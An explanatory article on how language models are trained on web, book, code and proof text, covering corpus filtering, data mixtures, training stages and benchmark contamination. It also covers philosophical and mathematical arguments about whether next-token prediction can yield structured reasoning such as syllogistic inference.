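# What language models learn from web, book, code and proof text, and whether it amounts to reasoning

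## What is a language model trained on, and what does it learn to do?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It can write by repeatedly picking a likely continuation. Developers make one by training a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start random, and training adjusts them until the network's predictions fit a huge collection of existing text, called the corpus. Chat assistants and coding assistants all begin this way. Researchers disagree about whether the network learns ways of arguing and calculating or only which words tend to follow which. Nobody can settle that without knowing what the corpus contains and what the training rewards.

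### Predicting the next token

Before text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. A common word usually gets its own token, while a rare one is split into several. Developers fix the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before training starts. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) uses a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a fairly typical size.

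At every position in a document the network takes in the tokens so far and puts out one probability for each token in the vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

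Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $p$ is the model's probability for $x_t$ given everything before it. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. Most software uses natural logarithms, which changes only the unit. Suppose a text begins "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25. If "Paris" is the next token, the loss on that token is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. At a probability of 0.5 it would be 1 bit, and at 0.001 about 10. A model that gave 128,256 possible tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 17 bits per token, which is roughly where an untrained network starts. After each batch of text, an algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes that change.

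Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next token, so the corpus can be very large. The loss depends only on the probability the network gives that token, not on how the network arrived at it. If a document reads "3x = 12, so x = 4", a high probability for "4" gives the same low loss whether the network in some sense divided 12 by 3 or has only seen that line many times in training. The loss also has no term for truth or validity, so the network is trained to predict fallacies in the corpus just as it is trained to predict proofs.

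This training directly produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well produce an answer, but it may also produce more questions, because the web also has pages that list questions.

### Where the text comes from

Most of the text comes from the web, and the usual starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's free archive of crawled pages. Most of the raw archive is spam, menus and duplicate pages, which are of little use for training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give an unusually complete account of the cleaning. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and code along with the models. The team began with 252.6 billion documents. They used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages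 other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Exact copies made up 67% of these. Removing them, along with near-copies and repeated boilerplate, left 9.7 billion documents.

The team next trained a small classifier to score each page for quality, using random web text as negative examples and collections of instructions, plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations as positive ones. "Quality" therefore means something like resemblance to a helpful answer. Low-scoring pages are removed, while high-scoring pages can appear in the training data as many as seven times. Other open corpora are filtered in a similar way. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how 96 Common Crawl snapshots were reduced to 15 trillion tokens of English text. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a stricter version of FineWeb, for which a language model rated pages for educational value and a classifier was trained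 on those ratings. The higher of two cut-offs kept 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original 15 trillion. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that only about 40% of the crawled documents pass the English filter alone. The web text that a model learns from is therefore very different from the web as people see it, and much of it is explanatory.

Books are the least documented source in the open literature. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, list Project Gutenberg, the archive of out-of-copyright books, among their sources and give books their own domain, for long narrative and expository text. The Olmo 3 recipe has no such domain. It includes Wikibooks, but uses academic PDFs instead of a large book collection. The team's crawler collected 238 million PDFs, and software converted them to plain text. Further filters removed duplicates, private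 documents such as bank statements, and files that were mostly tables, leaving 108 million.

Code comes mainly from public repositories on GitHub. Zhao and colleagues checked files for valid syntax, length, duplication and how much actual code they contained. The Olmo 3 team used a collection already filtered for educational value. Teams also define code differently, so two reports on the effect of "code" can be about quite different text. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the write-up of a small open model, counts bug reports, notebooks and StackExchange question-and-answer pages as code, though they are full of English explanation. Zhao and colleagues put such mixed material in a separate category, "Code-NL", and remove even the comments from what they classify as code.

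Training data includes several kinds of mathematical text. Research papers from the preprint server arXiv come with their source in LaTeX, the markup mathematicians use to type formulas, which preserves the notation. Web pages with lessons, exercises and worked solutions need special extraction because ordinary web cleaning tends to mangle equations. Zhao and colleagues also generated synthetic texts covering core concepts and common patterns of proof. Another source is formal proof libraries, the best known of which is mathlib. Its contributors write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each inference. Formal libraries are therefore almost the only kind of source that normally excludes invalid steps, but they are tiny compared with a web crawl and look more like program code than a textbook.

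### How much of each

The data mixture is the share of the corpus that comes from each kind of source. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared four public mixtures to find realistic ones for an experiment on warming models up with synthetic sequences, whose results are covered in a later section. One was C4, an older corpus of cleaned web pages. The other three come from recent open models, namely SmolLM3, OLMo3, and those of Marin, a project that trains models publicly.

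| Mixture (% of tokens) | Code | Mathematics | Natural language | Web text (part of natural language) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SmolLM3 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 85.0 | 79.8 |
| OLMo3 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 89.5 | 76.9 |
| Marin | 6.1 | 1.3 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Ordinary language dominates every corpus, and mathematics makes up less than 4% of each. A zero means that the corpus has no dedicated source of that kind, but its ordinary web pages still contain sums and derivations. The percentages also don't show that small sources get repeated. Ettinger and colleagues had 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and trained on 152 billion, so they used each page between four and five times on average, while at least two thirds of the cleaned general web pages went unused. To choose the proportions, they trained many very small models on different random mixtures, measured how well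 each one predicted the answers to a set of benchmark questions, and calculated which mixture should predict them best. The resulting mixture therefore favours text that helps with those benchmarks.

These shares also cover only the first stage of training. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose that stage because, they say, it accounts for most of the training tokens. That is true of OLMo3 and SmolLM3 (about 8 trillion of 11 trillion tokens), but not of Marin's 8-billion-parameter model. According to Marin's retrospective, the team used the mixture in the table for 3.78 trillion of 12.75 trillion tokens, then changed it more than once as data ran low and ideas improved. The mixture for a larger Marin model was 2.27% code and 0.50% text from the same mathematical collection.

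### From corpus to product

Language models are trained in stages, and the later stages are less and less like training on web text. The first stage, pre-training, is by far the longest. For Olmo 3, it covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

Mid-training is a shorter stage at the end of pre-training that gives more weight to selected material. The method is still next-token prediction. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the total, with a very different mix from earlier pre-training: about 19% synthetic mathematics (text that another language model wrote or rewrote), 20% code, 14% questions with answers, 6% instructions with responses, and 8% reasoning traces, which set out the intermediate steps to an answer. Plain web pages and PDFs made up only about a third. SmolLM3's mix changed more gradually. Over three phases, the share of code rose from 12% to 15% to 24%, and mathematics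 from 3% to 10% to 13%. A further stage made four passes over 35 billion tokens of reasoning traces, some of them from R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction again but on example conversations. Preference tuning then uses pairs of answers to shift probability towards the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a checker tests them, for example by checking whether the final number matches or the program runs correctly. Training then makes the successful answers more probable, so the goal is no longer to imitate existing text.

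So when a finished assistant solves a problem, its ability could come from the web pages, from a few billion tokens of worked solutions late in training, or from reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning may have been done on a different model. For example, DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning, and another model can then train on R1's traces as ordinary text. The product may also give the model search, a calculator or the ability to run code.

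Much of the research tries to avoid this problem by studying base models, but a model called "base" may already have been trained on instructions and reasoning traces. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included both in the mid-training of the Olmo 3 base model to prepare it for post-training. Anyone who wants to know what web text, books, code and proofs contribute by themselves has to check which checkpoint the experimenters used and what it was trained on.

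### What the leading developers disclose

Outsiders can't establish exactly what the best-known commercial models are trained on. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the summaries published in the summer of 2026 give limited detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the largest size category on the form. It names Common Crawl and lists general web content, reference works, technical documentation, source code, synthetic data and material from partners and hired professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, reports the same size category and names Common Crawl, GitHub and Hugging Face, along with mathematical data and "acquired physical texts", presumably mostly printed books. Neither company states how much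 of the data came from any source. Anthropic's summary also counts reinforcement learning data as part of the corpus, so readers can't tell which data was used at which stage of training.

Outside reviewers also find this thin. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a scorecard from an academic group that grades these summaries, gave Anthropic's section on public data sources 18 out of 100 for completeness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reported that the average company score fell from 58 to 40 in a year and that training data was among the most opaque areas. The drop may partly reflect new questions and newly included companies, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows poor scores on data in all three editions. The controlled evidence about training corpora therefore comes largely from open models, most of them far smaller than the commercial ones,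 and outsiders cannot check whether it applies to the largest systems.

### Ablation and contamination

With an open corpus, researchers can run ablations, the standard experiment in which they remove one ingredient, such as all code, train again, and measure what changes. If they remove code without replacing it, the model also trains on less text, and they cannot tell which of the two changes mattered. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the total amount of text fixed by adding proportionally more of everything else. Because this test compares code with the text that replaced it, a source can look harmful merely because its replacement was more useful for the benchmark.

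Training a model from scratch for every question takes a lot of compute, so Ettinger and colleagues often used a method that needs less. They took a model late in its training, trained it further on 5 billion tokens of the candidate data mixed with 5 billion of web text, and compared it with a copy trained further on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. This is a good way to choose data for mid-training, but it shows much less about what the same data would have done if used from the start.

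The other persistent problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training corpus. Benchmarks circulate on the web, in repositories and on forums, and crawlers collect them with everything else. A model may then score well because the answers were in its training data. Developers search the corpus for overlaps with the tests and delete what they find, which works better for verbatim copies than for paraphrases or translations. These searches can't settle whether it is fair to train on problems written to resemble a test. For mid-training, the Olmo 3 team had a model write 100 similar problems, with solutions, for each of the 7,500 practice problems that accompany MATH, a standard test of competition mathematics. The team's stated aim was to raise the score on that test. This is within the rules because the test questions themselves were kept out, but the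 test's problems are not unfamiliar to a model trained on about 750,000 closely similar ones.

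## What would count as structured reasoning?

A model that solves a problem after training on thousands like it may have stored the answer, learned a shortcut that works on most such problems, or learned the method. People can mean different things when they say that a model reasons, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. A very short argument is enough to show how these meanings differ.

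### One syllogism and three programs

The argument is a syllogism, which draws a conclusion from two premises:

> All poodles are dogs. All dogs are mammals. So all poodles are …

The right continuation is "mammals", and three quite different programs could produce it.

A lookup table stores passages, each with the word that follows it. If this passage is in the table, the program prints "mammals", and otherwise it has nothing to print.

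A word-association rule ignores the argument and prints whichever suitable word occurs most often near "poodles" and "dogs" in the corpus, say "mammals". It relies on surface statistics, which are patterns in how words occur together that a program can use without representing the question.

A variable-binding rule works on the pattern of the premises. From "All X are Y" and "All Y are Z", it produces "All X are Z". X, Y and Z are variables, or placeholders, and binding one means assigning it a word for the length of the problem. Given "All poodles are dogs" and "All dogs are mammals", the program binds X to "poodles" and Y to "dogs", checks that the second premise also has "dogs" in the Y position, binds Z to "mammals" and prints "mammals".

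Nobody could tell these programs apart by their output on the original text. Small changes to the text separate them, if the lookup table holds only the original passage:

| Premises | Lookup table | Word association | Variable binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All poodles are dogs. All dogs are mammals. | mammals | mammals | mammals |
| All wugs are daxes. All daxes are feps. | nothing | a guess | feps |
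| All poodles are dogs. All dogs are reptiles. | nothing | mammals | reptiles |
| All poodles are dogs. All cats are mammals. | nothing | mammals | no conclusion |

"Reptiles" is the right answer in the third row because the task is to work out what follows from the premises, whether or not they are true. In the last row, the premises imply nothing about how poodles relate to mammals, although the conclusion happens to be true.

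A test needs more than one kind of alteration, because a program can pass some of them without applying the binding rule. A program that just repeats the last word of the second premise prints "feps" and "reptiles", as the rule does. It fails on the cats, and it also fails if someone swaps the premises about wugs, because it then prints "daxes" and so restates a premise.

### Four claims and how to test them

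The most modest claim is that the model's method still works when the names and numbers in a problem change. Experimenters test this by keeping the form of the problem, replacing the particulars and comparing the scores. Many studies, covered in a later section, do this with school mathematics. The syllogism with invented words is a test of the same kind.

A stronger claim is that the model can combine known steps in new ways. Suppose its training text contained only two-premise syllogisms, and the test adds a third premise, "All feps are blickets", and asks whether all wugs are blickets. A program can derive the answer by using its own conclusion, "All wugs are feps", as a premise and applying the rule again. A fixed template for two premises doesn't allow this second step. The strength of the test depends on how sure the experimenter is that the longer chain was absent from training, which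 is easy to ensure with a small artificial corpus and very hard with a web crawl.

Both of those tests use only the model's answers. A further possible claim is that the model computes intermediate results and uses them. In the three-premise problem, the intermediate result is that all wugs are feps. To test this claim, an experimenter has to find the internal activity that represents that result, replace it with activity that represents something else, and see whether the final answer changes to match. Finding the information isn't enough, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use to produce its answer.

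The last claim is that the model's answer does not depend on having seen that answer in training. An experimenter can test this by searching the corpus for the answer, or by training a second model without the passages that contain it. With the poodle passage removed, the binding rule still gives the right answer and the lookup table does not. But the word-association rule also gives the right answer, because it draws on thousands of other pages about dogs, so a model can pass this test without the binding rule. Finding the answer in the corpus also doesn't show that the model lacks the method, just as someone who has memorised 7 × 8 may also know how to multiply.

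### Why correct answers do not settle it

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, so questioning alone cannot settle the matter. He imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so a very large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side is sensible. The machine finds a listed conversation that matches everything typed so far and prints its next line. Its replies are sensible whatever anyone types, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought up every reply.

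Block did not require an intelligent machine to work as people do. If Martians turned out to process information differently from us, he wrote, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claimed only that at least one kind of process, searching a list of prepared replies, doesn't count as intelligent. He admitted that he couldn't say much about the "richness" such a machine lacks, beyond suggesting that it might involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes even Block's limited claim and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

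Block's machine could not be built, since by his own rough estimate an hour's test would need 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, which was his aim. A language model, however, has to fit in a real computer. With 1,000 nouns there are 1,000 × 999 × 998 two-premise syllogisms of the poodle form, nearly a billion, and each further premise multiplies the number by almost a thousand. If a model does well on a large random sample of them, a list of stored answers is a very poor explanation of its success.

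That rules out a pure lookup table but not a mixture. Block suggested that a machine meant to converse only as well as most people might combine a modest store of replies with a bag of tricks. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, treat his machine as a null hypothesis, which evidence must refute before anyone accepts a more interesting explanation. They take it seriously because neural networks can memorise on a huge scale. In one experiment they describe, networks correctly retrieved the labels of millions of examples, even though the labels were random and there was no principle to learn. They still conclude that language models do more than retrieve, since the models can blend patterns from their training into new outputs. When a model appears to reason, the plausible alternative to its having learned a rule is therefore that it combines a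 large memory with shortcuts such as "repeat the last word".

### Systematicity

One way to expose such a mixture is to look for gaps between closely related problems. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn based an argument about the human mind on the absence of such gaps. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had memorised English from an enormous phrase book might know only one of them. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of human abilities systematicity, and explained it by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, are built from reusable parts and that mental processes operate on this structure.

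Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the point to inference. People who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and also from a sentence naming four people, can do the same when the sentence names three. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that someone could wire a neural network to behave this way, but objected that nothing in the design of networks at the time required it, since a network could just as well handle one, three or five items and fail on two, four or six. They argued that if a network implemented a system of symbols and rules, the rules would explain the thinking and the network would be only the hardware.

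Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument suggests which failures matter, though it doesn't show that a trained network can't be systematic. A model that completes the wug syllogism but fails when the premises are swapped has the kind of gap they described. Failure on a chain of 20 premises is weaker evidence of such a gap, because they allowed that longer arguments of the same logical type can be harder and that memory limits can hide what someone knows.

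Experiments have since weakened the suspicion that neural networks can't do this. Millière and Buckner describe SCAN, a set of artificial commands. Researchers train a network on some combinations of the commands and test it on others. For example, a network may learn "jump" and "walk twice" and then be tested on "jump twice". Early networks did much worse on the new combinations than on the ones they had trained on. Later networks based on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, reached good to perfect scores, some with changes to the design and others with extra training examples. In a 2023 experiment by Lake and Baroni, a standard Transformer trained on a stream of different artificial tasks generalised systematically, with accuracy and errors much like people's.

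So the architecture can learn to recombine known parts. But these networks' training was designed to teach this, and the results don't establish that training on web text, books and code has the same effect. Millière and Buckner add that the scores don't show whether the networks implement classical symbols or achieve the same thing with other kinds of parts. This matters for a theory of the mind but much less for whether a model reasons, because on Block's view of the Martians, unfamiliar machinery doesn't rule out reasoning.

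### Form, meaning and stochastic parrots

A different objection is that a model trained on text has nothing to reason about. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form, the observable side of language such as marks on a page, from meaning, which links form to something outside language. They write meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which speakers can use the expression $e$ to convey the intention $i$. They define understanding as recovering $i$ from $e$. They argue that a system trained only to predict strings cannot learn this relation from any amount of text, because it is given expressions but no intentions.

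Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. It becomes so good at predicting one speaker's replies that it can cut the cable and take his place. It handles small talk well, and when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has no useful answer, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with real sticks and bears. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, the bear question, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

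They also cite evidence about apparent reasoning in BERT, another early model. BERT had scored surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the items so that particular words no longer gave away the answer. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on overlap between the words of the two sentences, and it did worse than chance on examples designed so that overlap pointed to the wrong answer. This is good evidence that those models used word association on those tasks, but the finding can't be extended to later models without new tests.

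*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the position its slogan. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, by probability and without reference to meaning. Bender and colleagues argue that readers supply the coherence, because people automatically look for an intention behind any text in a language they know. The description combines two claims. The first, that a model has no communicative intention, may well be true, but no syllogism could test it. The second, that a model only stitches together sequences it has observed, is about mechanism, and correct answers to enough varied syllogisms about made-up things such as wugs and daxes would count against it.

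The argument about meaning is weaker against formal inference than against advice about bears, because nobody needs to know what a wug is to conclude that all wugs are feps. Bender and Koller allow that a system could perhaps learn syntax, and even some representations of the relations between parts of a sentence, from form alone. They argue that even a very large corpus would not be enough, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". But a system that learned the binding rule could handle unlimited new cases without storing any of them. Whether text contains enough information to learn such rules is partly a mathematical question, which the next section discusses.

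Even so, a system that applies the rule perfectly may not understand in Bender and Koller's sense. They argued that if software trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as software trained on matched translations, accurate translation might not require understanding. By the same logic, good performance on syllogisms would show that syllogisms don't require understanding. Their thesis is thus compatible with a model that passes all four tests.

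It also applies only to systems trained solely to predict strings. They concede that labels marking which sentences follow from which go beyond pure form. They also concede that the tests programmers include with their code, which pair inputs with correct outputs, could weakly connect the code to what it does, though a learner could use these tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. Real corpora contain a lot of such material, and later training adds judgements of whether an answer is correct.

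Millière and Buckner prefer to avoid the word "understanding". They separate referential competence, the ability to connect words with things, from inferential competence, the ability to relate words to one another, which includes giving definitions and deducing facts from premises. A text-only model might be weak at reference and good at inference. Under this division, the octopus example mainly concerns reference, while the syllogism concerns inference.

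### Fluency and thought

Mahowald, Blank, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, make a different distinction, between formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, and functional competence, which is the ability to understand and use it in the world. Reasoning is part of functional competence. They base the distinction on findings from neuroscience that the two rely on different mechanisms in the human brain. *Large Language Models* (2023) recounts that some people with aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still solve logic puzzles. Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of the time surprisingly good at formal competence but "spotty" at functional competence, where they often needed specialised training or outside tools.

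This explains why fluent prose is weak evidence of reasoning. Critics doubt that language and thought are so sharply distinct. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the distinction needs more justification, and that separate brain mechanisms wouldn't show that the two develop separately in a person.

A more recent reply, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), shifts the dispute from models' scores to their mechanisms. It examines how far present models separate the two competences, following the suggestion that they might be better at functional tasks if the two were as distinct as they are in the brain. If models lack this division, the paper suggests, developers may need new architectures or training methods to produce it. But none of the four tests requires a division, because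 the same parts of a network could match a verb to its subject and bind X to "wugs".

### Statistics and rules

Describing a model as next-token prediction or linear algebra isn't enough to show that it lacks some cognitive ability. Critics who infer this commit what Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy, which underlies much of the public argument, where people assume that a system does either statistics or reasoning. By the same logic, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. The conclusion follows only with the further premise that a system of this kind can't carry out the process in question.

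The syllogism shows how a rule can itself be a statistical regularity. In a corpus of valid syllogisms, one would find that

$$p(Z \mid \text{All } X \text{ are } Y.\ \text{All } Y \text{ are } Z.\ \text{So all } X \text{ are}) \approx 1$$

for practically any words X, Y and Z. A learner that estimates this probability separately for each trio of words ends up with a lookup table. A learner that finds the one regularity behind all the trios has the binding rule, and it has learned the rule from frequencies. It may also apply the rule by multiplying and adding numbers, and express the result as a high probability for "feps".

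Avoiding the fallacy doesn't prove that any particular model has done this. To show that, we need to find out which function from problems to answers the model learned, and how far that function agrees with valid inference. It may agree only in some cases. A model might apply the binding rule to short arguments about invented words and still print "mammals" after "All dogs are reptiles", because the familiar association outweighs the rule. It would then be more informative to describe which words, what order of premises and how many steps the model can handle when applying the rule than to answer yes or no.

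## How can predicting the next token teach patterns of argument?

A corpus of valid syllogisms contains a regularity that a network could use, but training teaches the network to use it only if doing so lowers the loss. A short calculation shows how much lower the loss could be.

### What a rule saves

Suppose a corpus consists of arguments of the form "All A are B. x is A. So x is B", where x is one of 1,000 equally likely names and each name is a single token. When the name first appears, even an ideal predictor can only give each name a probability of 1/1,000, so its loss on that token is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. When the name appears again after "So", a predictor that uses only the names' frequencies has a loss of another 10 bits. A predictor that binds x to the name and gives that name a probability of 0.99 has a loss of less than 0.02 bits. If B is one of 1,000 equally likely nouns,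 binding saves nearly 10 bits on the last word too.

A list of stored arguments could in principle reduce prediction error as much, but it would be impractically long, like the list of poodle syllogisms. A stored argument about Anna would also not help predict the same argument about Ben, whereas every argument in the corpus strengthens a binding rule, whatever its words.

However, a model needs to learn only as much of the rule as it takes to predict the corpus. In this corpus, a program that copies the most recent name does as well as one that checks the premises. Their predictions differ only on texts such as "All poets are liars. Anna is a poet. Ben is a pilot. So", where the next name is Anna but the copying program predicts Ben. If the corpus has many such texts, with the names in varying order, a model needs to keep track of who is a poet to reach a low loss.

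*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) tracks how a network learns a similar skill. The network was trained to output the value of one variable in a program where variables can take their values from other variables (as in "a = 5, b = a"). It first learned heuristics tied to particular lines of the program. Later it learned a general method for following the links between variables, which built on the heuristics instead of replacing them. So ordinary training can produce a rule for variable binding, at least when every problem in the corpus needs one.

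### Why step-by-step text helps

In the syllogism, everything needed for the prediction is in one passage, but many arguments join facts that rarely appear on the same page. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" as an example. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages about countries don't usually describe the climate of the capital. A model may do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris, although this adds no new information about the world.

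Their explanation is that training text is local: each document covers a few closely related things, and documents overlap. Suppose that A appears with B in training, and B with C, but never A with C. By the ordinary rules of probability,

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid A, B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

The term P(C | A, B) still needs A and C together. But suppose B screens A off from C, meaning that someone who knows B learns nothing more about C from A. Then P(C | A, B) equals P(C | B), and

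$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Both remaining terms describe pairs that do appear together. Let each variable be 0 or 1, with P(A=1) = 0.5, P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.9, P(B=1 | A=0) = 0.1, P(C=1 | B=1) = 0.9 and P(C=1 | B=0) = 0.2. Going through B gives

$$P(C{=}1 \mid A{=}1) = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.83$$

A predictor that can't connect A to C has to fall back on the overall probability of C. Since P(B=1) is 0.5, that is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55. It would also predict 0.55 when A is 0, although the correct probability is then 0.27.

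A model that writes out its steps samples a value for B instead of computing this sum directly. Given A=1, it writes "B=1" nine times in ten and then gives C a probability of 0.9. Otherwise it writes "B=0" and gives C a probability of 0.2. Only the average over many attempts is 0.83. The method also depends on the screening-off condition. If A also affected C by another route, the sum would be wrong however accurately the model had learned each link.

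Prystawski and colleagues proved that when variables form a chain and training shows only neighbouring pairs, predicting one variable from a distant one is less biased if the model goes through the variables in between. Their proof adds a term to the loss that pulls every prediction towards equal probabilities, without which the loss would place no constraint on pairs that never appear. They then trained small transformers on artificial data from ten networks of 100 linked variables. Each training sample listed the values of some of the variables, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared together. When samples covered variables that influence one another, the models predicted these held-out pairs much better if they first generated values for other variables. The models chose useful intermediate variables without help, and generating irrelevant ones did not improve predictions.

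The control conditions support this explanation. When each sample covered nearly all the variables, intermediate steps made little difference. When samples grouped variables that had little to do with one another, the models had no reliable links to chain together, and their guesses stayed close to the overall frequencies. Answering directly also took more data. A model that saw nearly everything, including the pairs held out from other models' training, needed over three times as much training to match a model that saw only local samples and wrote out steps. But models didn't need steps for pairs that appeared together in local samples, where direct answers were almost perfect.

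These worlds are much simpler than the one people write about, and the models wrote steps in the same format as their training data. Some evidence suggests that real solutions are local in the same sense. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) compares candidate solutions with training data by turning text into vectors and measuring their similarity. Single steps matched the training data more closely (a similarity of 0.935) than whole solutions did (0.760). Vector similarity doesn't establish that a step is valid, but the figures fit the idea that unfamiliar solutions are made up of familiar steps.

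Training text can show a model how to split a problem into steps, as well as the facts each step uses. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) considers a model that has learned only to multiply single digits, to multiply by 10 and to add. If it knows how to split the problem up, it can still work out 7 × 26 by computing 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that removing intermediate steps from training solutions significantly harms what models learn from them.

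### Inferring what the text leaves unstated

Good prediction also depends on things that a text never states, such as what kind of document it is. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, call such a hidden property a concept. If a page is a biography, for instance, a nationality is likely to follow a name. An ideal predictor weighs the possible concepts by how well they fit the text so far:

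$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{\text{concept}} p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, \text{concept})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{text})$$

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that the hidden property can be something loose, like a style, or something exact, like the numbers that define a regression problem.

Xie and colleagues used this to explain in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Evidence for a concept builds up quickly. If each example is four times as probable under one concept as under another, three examples multiply the odds in favour of the first by 64. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples the prediction becomes the best possible, even though real documents seldom look like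 such a list. Their proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly, that the training documents used the concept, and that the concept is distinct enough from the others. It therefore explains how a model could recognise that a passage is, for example, a proof by contradiction and continue accordingly, but not how a model could invent a form of argument that its corpus lacks.

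A predictor may also have to work out where it is within a pattern. Researchers study this with hidden Markov models, text generators that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes one that endlessly repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the next digit is random and that the one after it is 0. A reader who sees "10" can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random digit. For this reader, the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability 0.75. The two readers should therefore make the same prediction about the next digit but different predictions about the one after it.

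What separates the readers is their belief state, the probability that each gives to every hidden state. If η is the belief state written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while emitting token x, then seeing x changes the belief state to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

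A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens, so in principle it doesn't need to keep a running belief state. To test whether small transformers keep one anyway, Shai and colleagues trained them on text from hidden Markov models. They found that a linear formula could recover the belief states from the networks' internal activity. In one case, where many belief states shared the same next-token prediction, the distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched the next-token predictions poorly (0.31). Training on the next token had therefore taught the network to represent information about later tokens too.

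Two papers from 2026 study settings closer to real language models. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary-looking text while a hidden variable with eight values influenced its word choices. In a 110-million-parameter model trained only on that text, a readout of internal activity picked the right value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. A control model trained on text in which the variable changed at random reached 52% on the same documents, so most of the success came from recognising each value by its effect on the words, and knowing how the variable moves added only a little.

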